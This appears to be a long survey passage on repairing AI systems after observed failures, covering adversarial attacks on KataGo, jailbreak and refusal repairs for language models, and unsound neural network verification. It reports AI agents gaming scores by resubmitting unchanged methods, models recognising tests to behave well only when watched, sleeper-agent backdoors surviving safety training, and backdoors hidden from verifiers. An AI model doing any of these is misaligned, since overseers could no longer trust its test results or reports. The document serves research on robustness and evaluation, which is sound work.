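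The adversary learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions with little search and then stronger ones. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker must be able to run KataGo but doesn't need access to its weights. Researchers can repeat this training against any repaired version to get a new adversary.

### Training on hand-made positions

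In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding cyclic positions to its training. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other cyclic positions. This is a form of adversarial training in which people choose the examples.

The repair worked against the original adversary. Playing without search, the May 2023 version beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website. Tseng and colleagues report that the repaired program never lost to it, though they were presumably counting only games with search.

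Further training made the adversary effective again. After Wang and colleagues adapted it to the May 2023 version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues report a 92% win rate for a later adaptation that used 8% as much compute as the defence, but they give no search budget with that figure. One of their cyclic adversaries won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

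They also took an early copy of the adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack and trained it against the December 2023 version. It found a different weakness and won 91% of games against that version at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which it becomes superhuman. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It would normally recapture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the *superko* rule forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

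Wu examined the attack and, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, described it as a blind spot of only two or three moves. The network's estimates for these positions did not change with the superko rule. He suspects that the network overgeneralises from normal games, where the same shape is common and harmless. Older versions of KataGo also misjudge these positions, so the cyclic repair probably did not cause this weakness.

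In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. By May, neither attack worked well any more. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which aims for a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

This adversary took little compute to train. Its training started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had adapted a year earlier, and took 293 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor. That is 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 such days that KataGo's training had taken by then. Including the training of its predecessors, the adversary took 9% as much compute as KataGo.

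### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Writing positions by hand depends on people noticing each new variant, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They trained the 2022 version of KataGo partly against a frozen copy of the adversary (18% of games) and partly against itself. When its win rate stopped rising, they froze the repaired program and trained the adversary against it, repeating this cycle for nine rounds. The procedure resembles counterexample-guided repair, but a trained opponent replaces the verifier, so the loop can never end with a proof.

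In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

The ninth version still lost 42% of its games at 65,536 visits to the last adversary, which had trained against it. That adversary came at the end of a long series, so Tseng and colleagues trained another one separately, starting from the early copy that had led to the gift attack and giving it no access to the eight earlier repaired versions. It still learned a new form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

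The separate adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, slightly less than 5% of the ninth version's total compute. Most of that total, 21,700 GPU-days, went into KataGo's original training. The nine rounds of repair added about 6,600 GPU-days, so the adversary used 21% as much compute as the repair.

The repair also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original program beat the ninth version in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 points on the Elo rating scale. According to an estimate on KataGo's website, doubling the program's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so the repair weakened it less than halving its search would.

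### A different architecture

Other strong Go programs share the cyclic weakness, and they probably all use convolutional networks, which build up their evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings.

To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

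The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer and plays very badly in general. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't fully explain the vulnerability, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. This attack was less compute-efficient, since the further training took about 410 GPU-days and training the program itself had taken only 563.

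Tseng and colleagues combined the two designs at about the same time. They report that the hybrid was stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and did better on a set of known cyclic positions, but was still vulnerable to them.

### Replayed attacks and fresh attackers

The outcome of each test depended heavily on whether the adversary had trained against the repaired version. In the table, "replayed" means the adversary had not.

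| Repaired program | Adversary | Type of test | KataGo's or the transformer's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 version | Gift attack from 2023 | Replayed | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 version | Cyclic attack from 2023 | Replayed | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 version | New cyclic attack | Fresh | 4,096 | 75% |
| Version after nine rounds | Last in the series | Fresh | 4,096 | 59% |
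| Version after nine rounds | Trained separately | Fresh | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic attack | Replayed | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | Fresh | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 version. By the formula for a random test with no failures, its true win rate against that version is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that adversary playing its fixed strategy, and the new cyclic adversary won three quarters of its games against the same version.

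Even a test against a fresh attacker can mislead. At a search budget of 4,096 visits, the version after nine rounds lost 4% of games to the separately trained adversary and 59% to the last one in the series. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the separate adversary, the repair would have looked almost complete at that budget.

The repairs did increase the compute needed for a successful attack when KataGo searches a lot. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and quickly learned to beat the unrepaired program at high search budgets. Against the version produced by nine rounds of repair, the separately trained adversary stopped improving at 4,096 visits. The last adversary in the series did succeed at that search budget, but training it and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, and it won less often than the original adversary had against the unrepaired program.

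With little search, the nine rounds made little difference to the compute needed for an attack. The separately trained adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to beat the unrepaired program. These figures are only upper limits on the compute an attacker needs, because someone may find a more efficient method.

A defender that plays with 65,536 visits instead of 512 has to do 128 times as much search on every move. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed more extra search against the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget.

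### Why the repairs did not generalise

All the cyclic attacks look much alike to a person. The ring's size, its position and the stones inside it vary, but capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties is a defense that works every time. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks never learned to represent the ring as such, even after training on many games that depended on it. Learning to handle one variant therefore does little to help a network against the next.

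Researchers suspect that self-play leaves Go programs vulnerable. Training only against an equally strong opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. Both sides can misjudge which groups are safe in the same way, and neither will exploit the mistake.

In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu puts more weight on the number of variants. The outcome of a fight over a ring depends on its size, the liberties of every group involved, whether the inner group is already dead and many other details, so there are a great many variants. Fights between ordinary groups vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them. A new adversary finds one or two of the many remaining gaps and gains nothing by finding others.

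A reader had proposed instead that some of the attacks delay the disaster beyond what the network can predict. Wu rejected this explanation for the gift attack because the network can easily predict two or three moves ahead. He also pointed out that the attacks on the transformer and on the version after nine rounds are still cyclic attacks.

If rare data is the problem, more varied training might solve it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Some evidence supports this. When Wu added positions from the 2023 cyclic attack to the training data, that attack's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair. The 2023 adversary also built nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game, which could mean that fewer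 variants still worked.

The experiments so far can't settle the question, because nine rounds produced only nine adversaries, each trained from the one before, which is very little variety compared with the number of possible fights. Nobody knows how many attacks would be enough, and finding them took 18 times as much computation as the repairs. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend work on faster ways to find attacks. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it.

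### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has kept improving in ordinary play. According to its update log, the project released its first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began switching its self-play to them in late August. One of them is now its highest-rated network. The log contains no mention of cyclic positions.

The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which a shared blind spot rarely affects, so they don't show whether the weakness is gone. The change of architecture is also little reason for optimism, given how the earlier transformer fared, though the new networks are far stronger and had much more training. Nobody seems to have published a test of them against a new attacker.

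### No specification to verify

None of these repairs came with a proof, and no one has specified the cyclic weakness in a form a verifier could check. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could never take over and consistently do substantially better. This is a reasonable standard for judging games, but it doesn't define which moves are allowed in which positions.

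Requiring KataGo to save every ring in danger would take an exact definition of "in danger", which depends on how the fight would go with best play on both sides. The requirement would also sometimes rule out the best move, which can be to give up the ring and gain more elsewhere. And a proof about the network alone would not be enough, because KataGo chooses its moves by a search that runs the network many times.

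An exact rule did fix a simpler weakness. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues added a rule to the program's code that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own secure territory. The rule applies in every position, whatever the network recommends, so no opponent can use this trick again. With this rule, KataGo still lost 95.7% of its games to the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits.

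## Repairing language models after observed failures

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but nobody has written a specification of "harmful" that a verifier could check for every possible answer. KataGo's cyclic weakness lacks such a specification too. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means and how much practical help it gives. Researchers leave that judgement to people or another language model, and both make mistakes.

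Prompts are also harder to cover than images. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of only 20 tokens. A verifier also cannot work with ranges of words as it does with ranges of brightness, because words have no natural order. No simple region around a prompt contains all its paraphrases and nothing else, because changing one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one, and two prompts with no words in common can ask for the same thing. Erase-and-check's certificates cover only tokens that an attacker adds, and WARP's guarantee covers only the texts on its list.

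The evidence that a chatbot's repair worked is its failure rate on held-out prompts, but a low rate means little unless we know where those prompts came from.

### A filter for injuries in stories

In an early project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022) tried to stop a language model that continues stories from ever writing that a character is injured. They trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability that a continuation contains an injury. The system discards any continuation whose estimated probability is above a threshold and generates another.

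Ziegler and colleagues then repaired the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed, then a language model paraphrased these, and finally contractors searched again with a software tool. These rounds added about 19,000 labelled examples to the training data. The researchers removed the same number of ordinary examples so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

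The random test used 100,033 new continuations, of which people labelled 2,447 as injurious. The classifier missed 2 of these before the repair, and 3, 2 and 2 after the successive rounds. The test therefore showed no improvement in ordinary use, but it was far too small to detect one reliably. With a failure rate of 2 in 100,000, reliably detecting that a repair had halved the rate would take roughly two million labelled continuations.

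The low rate came mostly from a strict threshold. The system rejected every continuation with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, including around a quarter of the harmless ones. This mattered little because the language model could write another continuation, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests, however, would be close to useless.

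Ziegler and colleagues also had contractors attack each version of the classifier afresh. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure before the repair and 26 minutes after it. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The repair roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but contractors still found them. Most of the failures found in the final version also worked against earlier versions, so the repair had missed these weaknesses rather than created them.

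The team later said that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one member took about 40 minutes to write a flagrant injury example that passed the filter. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, so the classifier's training data included few flagrant ones. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise features of the contractors' writing, which would make it harder to fool with similar writing without making it more reliable on other text.

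### Repair from one example

Another approach is to accept that some attacks will succeed and repair the system quickly when they do. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. They point out that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release.

Their repair starts from one or a few successful jailbreaks from each of six families of attack. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at a range of harmful requests. Engineers then use these imitations and harmless prompts to train a *guard*, a separate model that screens each prompt before the chatbot answers it.

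Peng and colleagues built two held-out sets. One contained new prompts from the same six attack families, aimed at harmful requests not used in the repair. The other contained an altered version of each family, to represent attackers who modify a known method. After repair with one example per family, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the first set and 93.6% on the second, averaged over three chatbots. The fraction of the original success rate that remained was therefore 16 times as large for the altered versions (6.4% against 0.4%).

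The imitations contributed much of the benefit. Across both sets, 12% of attacks still succeeded when the guard trained on the observed jailbreaks alone, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations.

Every altered attack belonged to a family already used in the repair, so the 93.6% is no evidence about a seventh family. The test also didn't include a new attacker like the kind that exposed weaknesses in the repaired Go programs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

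Peng and colleagues also measured how often the repaired system refused harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The refusal rate rose only slightly, but the guard had been trained on other WildChat queries, and they had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. They concede that this tuning may partly explain the small increase.

The usefulness of rapid repair also depends on how much harm a single answer can do. Engineers may have time to notice an attack and respond if harm requires a long series of answers, but the repair comes too late if one answer can do serious damage.

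### Harmless prompts close to the failure

A chatbot that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so a repair also needs testing on prompts the model should answer. WildChat is an easy test because few ordinary queries resemble jailbreaks. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test that uses harmless prompts resembling the original failure.

Canesse and colleagues gave 15,314 harmful prompts from public collections to eight openly available models. The WildGuard classifier identified 6,380 harmful answers. They ranked these by how harmful they were, reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand, and kept 50. Every item is therefore a failure that the model actually produced. The selection favours the worst failures, so results on them may not carry over to milder ones.

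For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants, which change the wording but keep the harmful aim. Five are harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, and five are harmless prompts that reuse its most alarming words. Two scores summarise the results:

- the *harmful neighbour correction score* is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the failure and its variants) that the model refuses
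- the *benign neighbour preservation score* is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

Canesse and colleagues tested four repairs based on *activation steering*, which leaves the weights alone and changes the network's internal values while it runs, as DeepProv did for image classifiers. At a given layer, these values form a vector h. The simplest method, AST, adds a fixed vector r that makes refusal more likely:

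h′ = h + αr,

where α sets the strength. AST does this for every prompt, harmful or not. CAST adds the same vector only if h resembles the values that harmful prompts produce. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt and adds a second vector to counteract unnecessary refusals.

AlphaSteer computes the push from h itself:

h′ = h + λΔPh.

The matrix P removes the directions in which harmless training prompts vary, Δ turns what remains into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength. Suppose h consists of two numbers, and harmless training prompts differ only in the first, so P discards it. A harmless prompt at (3, 0) gets no push, and a harmful one at (3, 2) gets a strong one. A harmless prompt unlike those in the training data might lie at (3, 1) and get half as strong a push. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones may well get such a push.

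The table gives both scores in per cent, with harmful prompts refused first and harmless prompts answered second.

| Model | No repair | AST | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
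| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 |

Even without a repair, the models refused 18% to 40% of the reworded harmful prompts, although each model had answered the original prompt. A repair therefore deserves credit only for refusals beyond that baseline.

All four repairs made every model refuse more harmful prompts but answer fewer harmless ones. The best result came from AlphaSteer on Qwen, which refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of harmless ones. At the other extreme, AST made Gemma refuse more than 70% of harmless prompts.

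The ranking of the methods changes from model to model. AlphaSteer preserved harmless answers better than the other repairs on Qwen but worse than them on Llama 4 Scout, where even AST did well. One reason may be that Canesse and colleagues chose a steering strength separately for each model, and stronger steering tends to increase both kinds of refusal. With results at only one strength per model, it is impossible to separate the quality of a method from the effect of its setting.

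They also tested four of the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic questions that researchers often use to check general ability. The next table gives the change in MMLU accuracy, then the change in harmless prompts answered, both in percentage points.

| Model | AST | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −20.8 / −31.8 | −3.4 / −16.2 | −4.9 / −4.4 | −2.5 / −14.2 |
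| Mistral 7B | −21.6 / −36.0 | −1.2 / −7.8 | −10.3 / −3.4 | −11.9 / −3.2 |
| Llama 8B | −6.2 / −49.3 | −0.1 / −26.3 | −2.5 / −23.3 | −5.8 / −31.8 |
| Gemma 4B | −17.2 / −70.4 | −0.5 / −22.0 | −10.2 / −4.0 | −4.0 / −12.1 |

Canesse and colleagues stress that a model can start refusing harmless neighbouring prompts while its general ability stays nearly level. This happened with CAST on Llama 8B and Gemma 4B, which lost more than 20 points on those prompts and almost nothing on MMLU. But most of the other repairs also damaged general ability. With either AlphaSteer or AdaSteer, Mistral lost more than 10 points on MMLU and fewer than 4 on the neighbouring prompts. Repairs therefore need both tests, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

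The neighbours were a fairly lenient test of generalisation, because Canesse and colleagues trained the repairs on separate prompts from the same collections and tuned them on a validation set with the same kinds of neighbours. Although the tuning rewarded answering harmless prompts as well as refusing harmful ones, the repaired models still refused many harmless prompts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, they could refuse fewer harmful prompts or more harmless ones.

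Differences of a few points between methods mean little, because the refusal figures contain some error and can depend on which model wrote the neighbours. When three people checked 202 answers, they found that WildGuard had missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly labelled 4 other answers as refusals, so the true number of unnecessary refusals is probably somewhat higher than the tables show. Canesse and colleagues also repeated the experiment with neighbours written by GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large. The overall pattern held, but the share of harmless prompts that CAST answered fell by about 10 points on Llama 8B and Gemma 4B.

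### Repairs designed by AI agents

People designed all the repairs described so far, but in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 design them. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

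The score came from three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues computed how much of the possible improvement the repair had achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. They then took the geometric mean over the tests, which favours repairs that help on all of them. Closing 60%, 60% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 33%. If a repair closes none of the gap on one test, its overall score is zero.

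The agents never saw individual test questions, but they received scores for roughly 150 methods per failure. The best of so many noisy scores is probably partly due to luck, which is also why an engineer can't reuse a random sample to evaluate a network that was repaired on it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. They excluded the attempts they caught.

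Each failure also had a held-out test that the agents did not know about. On all ten of these tests, the method that scored highest in the search did better than the untrained model. The held-out tests were independent of the search, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that probe the same mechanism as the agents' tests. Some were much closer to the agents' tests than others. For power seeking, the held-out test used different games from the same collection of text adventures. For privacy, it used questions from the same benchmark about a different regulation. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, it used a new setting in which the model works with software tools.

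Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so these scores were no longer independent evidence for the chosen methods. They rely instead on Petri, whose results they had not yet used to select anything. In this auditing program, one language model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test, and grades its worst behaviour. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The repair did not generalise when agents optimised for only one test, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

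To protect other abilities, Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the rule could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the repairs very probably made the models worse at following instructions.

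These ability tests would not reveal unnecessary refusals either. Chen and colleagues scored the general knowledge test, MMLU, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the four answer letters. A model that would refuse the questions in conversation can still get full marks this way. They did check for unnecessary refusals in later experiments with larger models.

One of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and about 2,400 training examples, the repaired model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly in this experiment, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. The comparison with the released model covers only these ten failures.

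These repairs all require failures that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks without a clear standard of success, where people and other agents may both miss an agent's systematic errors. Developers could then be confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues restrict their claims to well-measured failures for a similar reason.

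### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an image classifier, a capable language model might behave well because it has recognized that someone is testing it. Tests often contain clues, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call a model's recognition of these clues *evaluation awareness*. It breaks the main condition for learning from a sample, because test prompts no longer represent the prompts the model receives in use, even if researchers carefully match their topics and wording.

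A simple model shows the size of the problem. Let p be the failure rate on prompts that the model takes to be real, and q the share of test prompts that it recognises as tests. Suppose that it always behaves well on those and that recognition is unrelated to how difficult a prompt is. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − q) · p.

For n test prompts without a failure, the bound from random testing becomes, with confidence 1 − δ,

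p ≤ (1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1 − q).

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the usual 0.3% bound on p from 1,000 clean tests rises to 3%, because only about 100 of them were informative. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about p, however many are run.

Repair makes the measured failure rate less reliable, because the rate can fall either when the model fails less often or when it gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the prompts it takes to be real, and recognises 20% of tests and passes them. Its measured failure rate is 8%. If training on the observed failures raises the share of tests it recognises to 90% but leaves the 10% unchanged, the measured rate falls to 1%. The repair then seems to have removed seven eighths of the failures, although the model's behaviour in use hasn't changed. New test prompts won't reveal this if they contain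 the same clues that they are tests.

One reply is that researchers can measure recognition and control for it. In experiments with larger models, including the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that increased evaluation awareness. This is sensible because a drop in measured failures is more convincing if q has not risen. But researchers can only apply the rule to recognition they detect, and a model might recognise a test without writing anything that shows it. Chen and colleagues also propose generating tests that are harder to distinguish from real use, which would lower q directly.

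In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a related failure of repair with "sleeper agents", language models they trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safe in tests without the trigger but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

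The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that training on known failures can narrow the conditions under which a model misbehaves without removing the behaviour. A random test would then find the behaviour only if it happened to include the trigger, and anyone searching deliberately would need some idea of what to look for. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

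## Verified networks that can still fail in use

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical function on a stated set of inputs, but a deployed network is a program that runs on a particular chip and may receive inputs outside that set. It can fail despite a valid proof because the chip rounds numbers or because the specification leaves out inputs that matter. The proof can also be wrong if the verifier has a bug.

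### Rounding

Most proofs treat weights and brightness values as exact real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 digits. The number 2^53 + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2^53. The sum

2^53 + 1 − 2^53

therefore comes out as 0 if the computer adds first and as 1 if it subtracts first. A layer of a neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines.

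Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, for example by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes their bounds sound for an ideal network that computes in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues proved that the bounds can still be wrong for the deployed network, whose output depends on the order and precision of its operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on networks built to behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on certain machines.

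Untampered networks can also violate specifications that a verifier has proved, as Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images that it had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. The worst image in the perturbation set was then so close to being misclassified that random changes of about two ten-millionths per pixel could cause a misclassification. They ran the network in five standard ways on a processor or graphics card, and found counterexamples to proved specifications in 82 of the 320 resulting cases. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

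The false proofs were for the dimmed images, which Jia and Rinard had deliberately placed at the edge of what the verifier could prove. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, and it certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were too loose for rounding to produce a false proof here, although Jia and Rinard could still make it produce one with a specially built network.

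### Accidental errors and deliberate deception

Loose bounds might therefore protect ordinary users. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier he had developed with Tobler and Syeda. It certifies an image if the leading score exceeds every other score by more than L · ε, where ε is the maximum total length of the change to the image and the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the difference between two scores can change. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but it assumes that the network makes none either.

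Murray first examined ordinary networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. He found false certificates for all three, but only at values of ε between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the values people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, he ran PGD on every certified test image and found no counterexample.

He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while the ideal network stayed almost the same. Accuracy on MNIST barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. PGD now found counterexamples for 24 of these. It found 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified images.

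Accidental rounding errors are thus a minor concern at these values of ε for engineers who trained their own network and run it in the usual 32-bit format. Anyone who downloads a network from a stranger faces a greater risk, because the certifier gives almost the same results for an honest network and a doctored one. Voráček and Hein found a similar contrast for randomized smoothing. Accidental errors are more serious at lower precision. Murray found false certificates for ordinary networks in a 16-bit format at values of ε up to about 0.009.

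### Proofs that allow for rounding

Engineers can avoid the problem by using *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Jia and Rinard describe a version where the values inside the network are multiples of s₀ and the weights are multiples of s₁, so every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computer's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, regardless of the order of addition. For example, with s₀ = 1/256 and s₁ = 1/128, the step is 1/32,768, and a computed result of 5.3 steps rounds to the exact answer, 5 steps.

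The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. But engineers have to build the network for this coarser arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

Murray's remedy keeps floating-point numbers and makes the certificate harder to get. An image now needs

lead > L · ε + D,

where D is an upper bound on how much rounding can change the difference between two scores. It covers rounding on the image itself and on every other image in the perturbation set. If L is 10, ε is 0.3 and D is 0.05, the leading score must be ahead by more than 3.05 instead of 3. Raising L could not replace D, because rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical.

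The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for networks that run in the 32-bit format. For the last column, Murray also ran each network at higher precision before deployment and used the measured errors to tighten D.

| Dataset | ε | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
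| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Accounting for rounding lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in a sum, and CIFAR-10 images have many colour values and a small ε, so D is large compared with L · ε. Network size isn't the cause, since a handwriting classifier of the same design lost less than one percentage point. With ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell much further, from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray had set up the comparison in ERAN's favour.

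The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified none of the images with counterexamples on the doctored networks. It takes a few milliseconds per image. Allowing for rounding does not reduce the number of images it certifies in the 64-bit format, but in the 16-bit format it cannot certify any. The proof also assumes that the chip rounds each operation separately to the nearest available number. The theory does not yet cover chips that merge several operations into one or add up 16-bit products at higher precision.

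### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the ideal network. Mixed-integer complete verifiers rely on a general-purpose solver, which rounds its own numbers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness was very different from what a leading complete verifier computed. They could also insert a *backdoor*, a misbehaviour that a chosen input triggers, without the verifier detecting it. Slightly changing the weights before verification defeated this attack, but they suspected that others were possible. Szász and colleagues point out that sound verifiers based on bounds, like those described above, do not have this weakness.

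Ordinary programming mistakes in a verifier can go unnoticed, because a single verifier's "holds" result is accepted if nobody finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a set of vision transformer problems. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore created *SoundnessBench*, a collection of problems with known answers. For each problem, they chose a point near the edge of a perturbation set and trained a small network to misclassify it by a narrow margin. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network robust against everything PGD found. They planted 260 counterexamples in 26 networks this way.

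Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD from 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept for the benchmark the 206 of 260 cases in which the attacks found nothing. A verifier that returns "holds" on any of these is wrong. The hidden points are hard to find because they lie so close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. In one network, the average distance was less than 0.0003, while each input value could vary by 0.5 in either direction.

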